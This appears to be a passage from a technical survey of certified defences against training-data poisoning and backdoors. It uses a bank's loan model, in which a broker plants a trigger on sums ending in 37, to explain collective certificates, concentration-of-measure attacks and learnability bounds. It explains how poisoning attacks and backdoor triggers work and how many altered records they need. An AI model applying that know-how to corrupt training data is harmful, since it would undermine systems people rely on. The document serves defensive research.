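If the predictions for all three applicants depended on the same five records, deleting those records would reverse all three, and the certified accuracy would be exactly right. The gap between certified accuracy and actual accuracy under attack depends on how much the predictions rely on the same records.

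A *collective certificate* bounds how many predictions one attack can change. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) develops one for learners that take a vote. Suppose three classifiers vote on three applicants and each decision is two to one. Classifiers 1 and 2 form the majority for the first applicant, 2 and 3 for the second, and 1 and 3 for the third. By inserting one record, an attacker can control any one classifier. He can reverse any of the three decisions, so none can be certified individually, but he can't reverse all three because each classifier belongs to only two of the majorities.

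With more classifiers, Chen and colleagues represent each one with a variable that is 1 if the attacker controls it and 0 if not, and a solver finds the values that change the most predictions. They tested this on 10,000 predictions from a data set about bank customers, with 20 classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. At a budget of one insertion or deletion, 9,599 predictions had individual certificates, leaving 401 that might change. The collective certificate showed that at most 282 could change together. At a budget of five, the individual certificates left 5,314 that might change and the collective limit was 5,070, a much smaller relative difference. Chen and colleagues think this is because a larger budget gives the attacker far more combinations to choose from, so one of them is more likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

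The exact calculation is NP-hard. For harder tasks, one method splits the test inputs into groups, finds the worst attack on each group and adds up the damage. The total is an upper limit on the damage from any single attack, because no attack can damage a group more than the worst attack on that group. On CIFAR-10 with 50 classifiers, this method proved 8,694 of 10,000 predictions safe at the smallest budget tested, while certifying each prediction individually proved 8,221 safe. Running the solver on the whole problem with a time limit proved only 8,393 safe.

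The difference can be much larger when there are few training labels. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that classify linked items, such as research papers that cite each other. In one test, the learner had 20 labelled papers and the attacker could change four of the labels. No prediction was robust on its own for any of the network designs. Yet for every design shown in the comparison, any one attack would leave over 40% of the predictions on a sample of 50 papers unchanged. These results are for infinitely wide networks, and real networks match them only approximately.

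The choice of measure can also change which learner looks best. With two changed labels, one learner had the highest accuracy under per-input certificates, while another kept the most predictions under the collective certificate. Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that the collective figure barely fell as the budget grew from about 15% to 30% of the labels, which they cannot yet explain.

None of this helps an individual applicant much. Even if at least 40% of predictions survive every attack, the ones that survive may differ from attack to attack, and hers may be the one the attacker wants to change. Collective certificates also assume that the same trained classifier is used for everyone. Balcan and colleagues mention attackers who can make a system retrain and can change their poison from one input to the next. Against such attackers, the bank should count per-input certificates, since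 each applicant may face the attacker's whole budget.

### A limit on average loss

Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 bound also covers overall performance, but it isn't derived from guarantees for individual inputs. In their setting, an attacker adds poisoned examples amounting to a fraction ε of the clean data. The defender discards outliers and then chooses the classifier with the lowest total loss on the remaining data.

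To get an upper bound, pick any classifier that the defender could have chosen. Since he minimizes the total loss, his result is no higher than that classifier's. Divided by the number of clean examples, it is therefore at most

average loss on the clean data + ε × (largest loss on any example that could pass the filter).

If these numbers are 0.05 and 0.5, and ε is 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean examples alone is at most 0.2. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 20% of the clean examples can be misclassified. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the classifier that minimizes the bound.

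This becomes an approximate bound for new inputs if we assume that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the filter removes little that matters from the clean data. With 30% poison and an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class, Steinhardt and colleagues obtained upper bounds of 7% error for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error on the digits to 40%.

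The 7% is a limit on the average, so any particular image could still be mislabeled. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledged this and said they were concentrating on attacks against overall performance. Per-input certificates can be combined to give a limit on the average, but such a limit doesn't guarantee any individual prediction unless it is low enough to rule out every error.

### When the attacker also changes the input

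Suppose the broker who planted repaid loans for sums ending in 37 tells a client to ask for 20,037 instead of 20,000. A certificate for the 20,000 request doesn't cover the request for 20,037.

However, the bank can certify the prediction for 20,037 when the application arrives. Let x' be the application with the trigger, S the clean records and T the poisoned ones. If the budget covers the broker's changes, a certificate for x' shows that L(T)(x') = L(S)(x'). The application, trigger included, therefore gets the same label that a learner trained on clean records would have given it.

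This protects the bank only if L(S)(x') = L(S)(x), meaning that the trigger doesn't change the prediction of a classifier trained on clean data. Wang and Feizi give this as the condition for voting certificates to carry over to backdoors. The condition seems reasonable for a sum ending in 37, because nothing in the clean records connects that ending with repayment. But if the broker's trigger also includes a false income of $300,000, the clean classifier might well approve the loan too, and the certificate would be correct without protecting the bank.

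A guarantee that doesn't need this condition has to cover changes to the input as well. Let N(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker could substitute for x, with x itself included. The extended definition requires that

L(T')(x') = L(T)(x) for every T' in Δ(T) and every x' in N(x).

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how such guarantees can be understood by treating training and one prediction together as a single function whose input includes the training set.

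Separate certificates for the training data and the input do not guarantee that a prediction will hold when an attacker changes both. Suppose a one-nearest-neighbour learner has white points at 3 and 5 and a black point at 8. Input 5 stays white after any one removal, and with the full training set every input between 4 and 6 is white. But if the attacker removes the point at 5 and moves the input to 6, the prediction becomes black because the nearest remaining point is the one at 8.

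Early attempts at a joint certificate used randomized smoothing. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed this was possible in theory but reported that existing methods had limited effectiveness. *RAB* (2020) trains many classifiers on noisy copies of the whole training set. Each copy therefore contains every poisoned image, so the noise must be strong enough to hide them all at once.

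Rose and Oprea reduce this problem by training each classifier on a small random sample and adding noise to both the sample and the new input. Their budget limits how many examples can be replaced, how far each one's features can move, how much its label can change and how far the new input can move.

The proof uses *f-divergences*, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. The method first bounds how far any permitted attack can move the distribution of noisy samples and inputs. It then finds the smallest lead the winning label could have over the runner-up after a shift of that size. If that lead cannot be negative, the prediction is robust.

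The simplest member of the family is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If an attack moves the distribution by at most τ, the top prediction's probability can fall by at most τ and the runner-up's can rise by at most τ, so the prediction cannot change if its lead is more than 2τ.

Suppose the bank trains on samples of 50 from 10,000 records and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of two units to every feature. An attacker can alter 100 of the records, but not their labels, and can move each of those records and the new application by up to one unit of distance. A sample contains no altered records with probability 0.605, one with probability 0.306 and two with probability 0.076. If it contains s altered records, the attacker has moved the sample and the application by a combined distance of at most √(s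 + 1) units. The total variation is then at most 0.20 for s = 0, 0.28 for s = 1 and 0.33 for s = 2. Averaging over all values of s gives τ of about 0.23, so a lead above 0.47 is safe.

Without noise, the method treats any sample with an altered record as lost. That gives the same condition as bagging, which here requires a lead of 0.79 and doesn't allow for any change to the application. An applicant with a lead of 0.72 would get a certificate from the noisy learner but not from bagging. This assumes that her lead stays at 0.72 when noise is added, but noise makes the classifiers less accurate.

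On handwritten ones and sevens, Rose and Oprea report a certified accuracy above 45% when the attacker could alter 2% of the training images as well as the test image. RAB gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5%. The attacker could move each image by a distance of 1, which is enough to turn one black pixel white if brightness runs from 0 to 1. A white patch of three by three pixels on a black background would need a distance of 3. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger, the method's advantage over plain bagging almost disappeared when each training image could move by 2. So far, the method seems suited to faint triggers, and it needs many classifiers (10,000 for the digits).

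### Detection, missing certificates and other changes

A certificate doesn't show whether the training data is poisoned. The broker's false records may leave an ordinary applicant's refusal as secure as before, so the bank can correctly certify that refusal while the backdoor is still in the data. Even if the bank certified its decision on every ordinary application in a test set, it would have no evidence that its records were clean.

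A missing certificate doesn't show that a prediction is vulnerable unless the method is exact. When the exact method of Sabanayagam and colleagues can't certify a prediction, some permitted set of false labels would change the prediction of the infinitely wide network. But that doesn't mean that anyone planted such labels, or that the current prediction is wrong. Changing one label could reverse the first loan applicant's refusal, but if all the labels are true, the bank has no reason to reverse it.

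An attacker can also make changes outside the admissible set. Sabanayagam and colleagues certify against false labels but assume that the attacker can't change the links between papers, so their certificates don't cover an added false citation. Rose and Oprea allow replacements but no insertions or deletions, so a prediction they certify against changes to 2% of the images has no certificate against one extra image. One extra image among thousands probably wouldn't change the prediction, but their theorem doesn't guarantee this.

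## How much robustness any learner can have

A learner that ignores its data is perfectly robust, so robustness is limited only if the predictions must also be accurate. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) combines both requirements in the *adversarial risk*. This is the chance, over a random training set and a random new example, that some admissible change to the training set makes the learner mislabel the example. With two labels, if 4% of predictions are wrong and 7% are not robust, the adversarial risk is between 7% and 11%.

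Results about this risk assume that the clean examples are independent draws from one source. The learner looks for a good rule in a given class, such as all linear classifiers. In the *realizable* setting, some rule in the class is always right. In the *agnostic* setting there may be no such rule, so the learner's error rate is compared with OPT, the lowest error rate of any rule in the class.

The *sample complexity* is the number of clean examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. It depends mainly on the *VC dimension* of the class, written d, which is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The rules "white up to c, black above" have d = 1 because they can give any single number either colour but can't make a smaller number black and a larger one white. Linear classifiers with nine features and a constant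 have d = 10.

### From a small chance of error to near certainty

In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least 5,116 heads is about 1%. But 99% of sequences have at least 4,884 heads, and changing 232 tails to heads brings any of these up to at least 5,116. Someone who can change 2.3% of the tosses can therefore raise the chance of reaching 5,116 heads from 1% to 99%.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the same is true of training sets, with "the learner mislabels x" as the event. Let p be the chance that a deterministic learner mislabels x when it trains on m random clean examples. An attacker can raise this chance to 1 − q by replacing at most

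√(m ln(1/(pq)))

examples. For m = 10,000 and p = q = 0.01, that is 303 replacements. If p is only 0.0001, it is still only 371. For a million examples and p = 0.01 it is about 3,035, so the necessary share of the data falls from 3% to 0.3%.

The proof works for any learner because it uses only the distance from a training set to the nearest one on which the learner mislabels x, measured in replaced examples. Replacing one example changes this distance by at most 1. A standard inequality for independent draws then implies that the distance is rarely far from its average, a phenomenon called *concentration of measure*. Since the distance is zero for 1% of training sets, its average is at most 152, and it exceeds that average by another 152 for at most 1% of training sets.

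Therefore, when the learner labels x correctly, the flip distance under replacements is nearly always at most 303. When it is, no sound method can certify a larger distance.

The attacker needs no false labels. He replaces true records with other true records that are unrepresentative in a way that helps the attack. But he has to know x, the correct labels and the whole training set before he starts, and the original proof doesn't give him a practical way to find the replacements. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that needs the same number of replacements up to a constant factor and decides whether to replace each example without seeing the later ones. The algorithm has to evaluate the learner on many trial training sets, which could take a great deal of computation for a large network.

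### Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

Gao and colleagues proved a seemingly opposite result in the realizable setting. If a class is learnable from clean data and the attacker's budget b grows more slowly than m (for example, b = √m), then a learner exists whose predictions are almost all correct and certified at budget b once m is large enough.

Their learner trains a model on each separate part of the data and predicts by a vote among the models. If the attacker can't reorder the examples, the learner splits the m examples into √(bm) parts of √(m/b) each. The table shows the case b = √m.

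| Training examples | Budget | Parts | Examples in each part | Most votes the attacker can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 31,600 | about 32 | 3.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% |

As the data grow, each classifier gets more examples and the attacker controls a smaller share of the votes. Suppose the classifiers in the last row are wrong on 2% of inputs on average. An attacker with 1% of the votes can cause a mistake only on inputs that at least 49% of the classifiers already got wrong. That can be true of at most 2/49 of the inputs, or about 4%.

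This doesn't contradict the concentration result, which requires some existing chance of error to amplify. Compare two learners that are each wrong 1% of the time. One mislabels the same 1% of inputs whatever clean data it gets, and the other mislabels every input on 1% of training sets. The concentration attack works on every input against the second learner, but it gives no way to attack the inputs that the first always gets right. Hanneke and colleagues also note that results of this kind don't establish what fraction of inputs is vulnerable.

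For most inputs, a large vote makes p extremely small. If 1,000 classifiers each have an independent 10% chance of mislabelling x, the chance that a majority does so is below e⁻⁵⁰⁰. With 10,000 training examples, the concentration formula then guarantees that an attack exists only when more than 2,200 replacements are allowed. A typical vote of 900 to 100 is certified against 399 replacements, if each replacement affects one part. Conversely, if a learner's prediction on x is correct and robust to 1,000 replacements on even 1% of training sets of this size, p must be less than one in 10⁴¹.

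### Budgets proportional to the data

The guarantee no longer holds when the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues show this with points on two circles, one above the other. Points on the upper circle are positive and those on the lower one are negative, so a horizontal plane between the circles classifies every point correctly.

The attacker picks a short arc around the target and the diametrically opposite arc on the other circle, and flips every label in both. With a budget of 3%, each arc can hold 1% of the data, so the attacker changes about 200 of 10,000 labels. A tilted plane now fits the altered data perfectly, so the learner can't distinguish them from clean data produced by a different linear rule, under which the target has the other label. A learner that would learn that rule from clean data must therefore misclassify the target here. The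 attacker can do this to nearly any target, so the adversarial risk approaches 100%.

The theorem applies to every learner whose error on clean data eventually falls below any given level for every linear rule. A learner can avoid the attack by giving up this guarantee. If it rules out such short arcs, the attack fails, but it mislabels about 2% of inputs when the arcs are real. That is much better than leaving every prediction open to a targeted attack.

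Hanneke and colleagues showed that in the realizable setting, when the attacker can replace a share η of the examples, the lowest adversarial risk a learner can guarantee is of order dη. More data doesn't reduce this risk, because the number of examples the attacker can replace grows too.

Some error is unavoidable. Suppose the bank has 10,000 records and an attacker can replace ten of them, so η = 0.1%. Nine rare occupations have ten records each, and all the other records come from one common occupation. The outcome depends only on occupation, and the bank can't infer one occupation's outcome from another's, so d = 10. For an applicant in a rare occupation, the attacker can replace all ten relevant records, and the bank has to guess. These applicants are 0.9% of the total and the guess is wrong half the time, so the bank's error is at least 0.45%. More data wouldn't lower this bound if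 η and the proportions stayed the same, because with a million records each rare occupation would have 1,000 and the attacker could replace all of them.

To achieve the rate, Hanneke and colleagues again use a vote, but with parts of a fixed size, about 1/(7η) examples. For η = 0.1% and a million examples, there are 7,000 parts of about 143 examples each, and the attacker can reach at most one part in seven. The best error rate for one classifier in this setting is roughly d divided by its number of examples, or about 7% for d = 10 and 143 examples. The attacker can make the vote wrong only where at least 5/14 of the classifiers were already wrong, which is at most about 20% of inputs. Both 0.45% and 20% are multiples of dη = 1%, but they are far apart, and Hanneke and colleagues leave closing such gaps as an open problem.

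A vote among linear classifiers usually isn't a linear classifier. If the bank needs a single linear rule, it can use a learner with a risk of order d³η. At d = 10 this is 100 times larger, though nobody had shown that the extra factor was necessary.

### When no rule is always right

Loan outcomes don't follow any rule perfectly, so the agnostic setting is closer to the bank's problem. The simplest case has one input and a random label, like a coin toss. The learner sees 10,000 tosses and predicts the next one, whose outcome the attacker already knows.

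No learner can predict a fair coin with less than 50% error, even without an attack. If the learner predicts whichever side came up more often in past tosses, an attacker who changes 100 of those tosses can make it wrong about 98% of the time, because that side's lead is usually small enough for 100 changes to reverse.

Any other sensible deterministic learner has the same weakness, though perhaps for a biased coin. As the coin's chance of heads rises from 0 to 1, the learner's chance of predicting heads goes from near 0 to near 1, so for some coin the learner predicts heads with probability one half. The attacker can then produce either prediction with on the order of √m changes, by the concentration result. This brings the learner's error close to 100%, while the best possible error is at most 50%.

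Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to an error of about twice OPT or more. They also found a deterministic learner with an error of at most C × OPT plus a term of order dη, for some constant C. The first result means C is at least 2, so if the best rule misclassifies 10% of loans, a guarantee of this form can't be lower than 20%.

Random learners can do much better. Suppose the learner draws 101 of the 10,000 tosses at random and predicts their majority. Only about one of the attacker's 100 altered tosses ends up in the sample, and one toss seldom decides a majority of 101. The error on the fair coin rises from 50% to about 58%, rather than to 98%.

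Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) extended this to every class with a finite VC dimension in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. The lowest achievable *excess error* (the error under attack minus OPT) is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, the two rates compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Poisoned share η | Realizable setting, dη | Agnostic setting, √(dη) |
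|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Halving the excess error in the agnostic setting means cutting the poisoned share to a quarter.

Their learner chooses a classifier at random, with probability proportional to e^(−t × loss), where the loss is the classifier's error rate on the training data. Replacing a share η of the data changes each loss by at most η, so no classifier's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2tη). A smaller t makes the choice more stable but makes accurate classifiers less likely to be chosen. With 1,000 candidate classifiers, a million examples and 100 replacements, the best compromise is t ≈ 263, which limits the change in each probability to a factor of 1.054. The proof then guarantees an error at most about 14 percentage points above that of the best candidate.

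For infinite classes the proved constants are much less useful. The upper bound is 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)). With d = 10, it falls below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, only if the attacker controls less than about one example in 12 million. The lower bound is √(dη)/36, which is 0.28% for the same d when η = 0.1%. These bounds show how the damage grows with η and d, but a bank could not use them to set a budget.

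An attacker who sees the random choices could change the tosses that the learner will draw. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by having the learner compute its probability of predicting heads, draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and predict heads if r is below that probability. If an attack lowers the probability from 50% to 42%, the prediction changes only when r lies between 0.42 and 0.50, even if the attacker knows r. The source of the data must not depend on r, because someone who knew r could choose a coin for which that value is bad.

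### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These rates are averages over inputs, but some inputs are much easier to learn than others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for each input. Suppose even the most efficient learner needs s clean examples to predict x reliably. Under the conjecture, no learner with m training examples can tolerate more than on the order of m/s insertions and deletions. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the source of the data could make the learner's chance of giving x its most likely label no better than a uniform guess. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data by requiring, for example, that swapping two labels throughout the training set also swaps the predictions.

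One case they prove is pure memorization, where the label of one input reveals nothing about the others. With 1,000 equally common inputs, a learner needs about 1,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing x at all. A training set of 100,000 contains about 100 examples of x, which matches m/s, and an attacker who can alter all of them removes everything the learner could know about x. They also prove a case in which the learner can already sort inputs into k groups and only has to learn each group's label.

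They also give a more general argument. Suppose two possible sources of data require different labels on x, and let δ be the total variation between them. Any learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the sources apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing a share of the data of order δ. This would prove the conjecture if 1/δ examples were also enough, but often they aren't. Wang and colleagues present classes with Gaussian distributions as a third proved case, but that proof also bounds s only from below, so it seems incomplete.

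Noisy labels appear to make the conjecture false as written. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, predicting its more likely side with about 98% reliability takes some 10,000 tosses, so s is 10,000 and a million tosses give an m/s of 100. But those million tosses contain about 510,000 heads, so an attacker must change around 10,000 of them to reverse the majority, which is 100 times m/s. If the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, s is about a million and m/s is 1, yet the majority of a million tosses is typically hundreds of tosses from a tie. With enough tosses of this second coin, the tolerance is about 1,000 times m/s. The factor keeps growing as the coin gets closer to fair, so no constant is large enough for every coin. The conjecture seems much more likely to hold for tasks where the correct label is nearly certain and the difficulty lies in finding relevant examples.

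For tasks where the limit of order m/s holds, voting is close to the best possible defence. If m/s classifiers, each trained on about s examples, agree well enough, the certified radius is also of order m/s, so no other learner could improve on it by more than a constant factor. Gaining robustness then requires a classifier that learns from fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically altered copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers reached their previous accuracy with half as many images, so the vote could have twice as many parts. It then tolerated about twice as many insertions and deletions at similar certified accuracy. On German traffic signs, the classifiers needed only a quarter to a third of the images, and the number of tolerated changes more than tripled.

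Nearest-neighbour learners tolerated far more poisoning than voting when low accuracy was acceptable, but they compared images by hand-designed features instead of raw pixels. When the classifiers in the vote used the same features, the vote became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour learners. The advantage apparently came from needing fewer examples, as the conjecture would predict.
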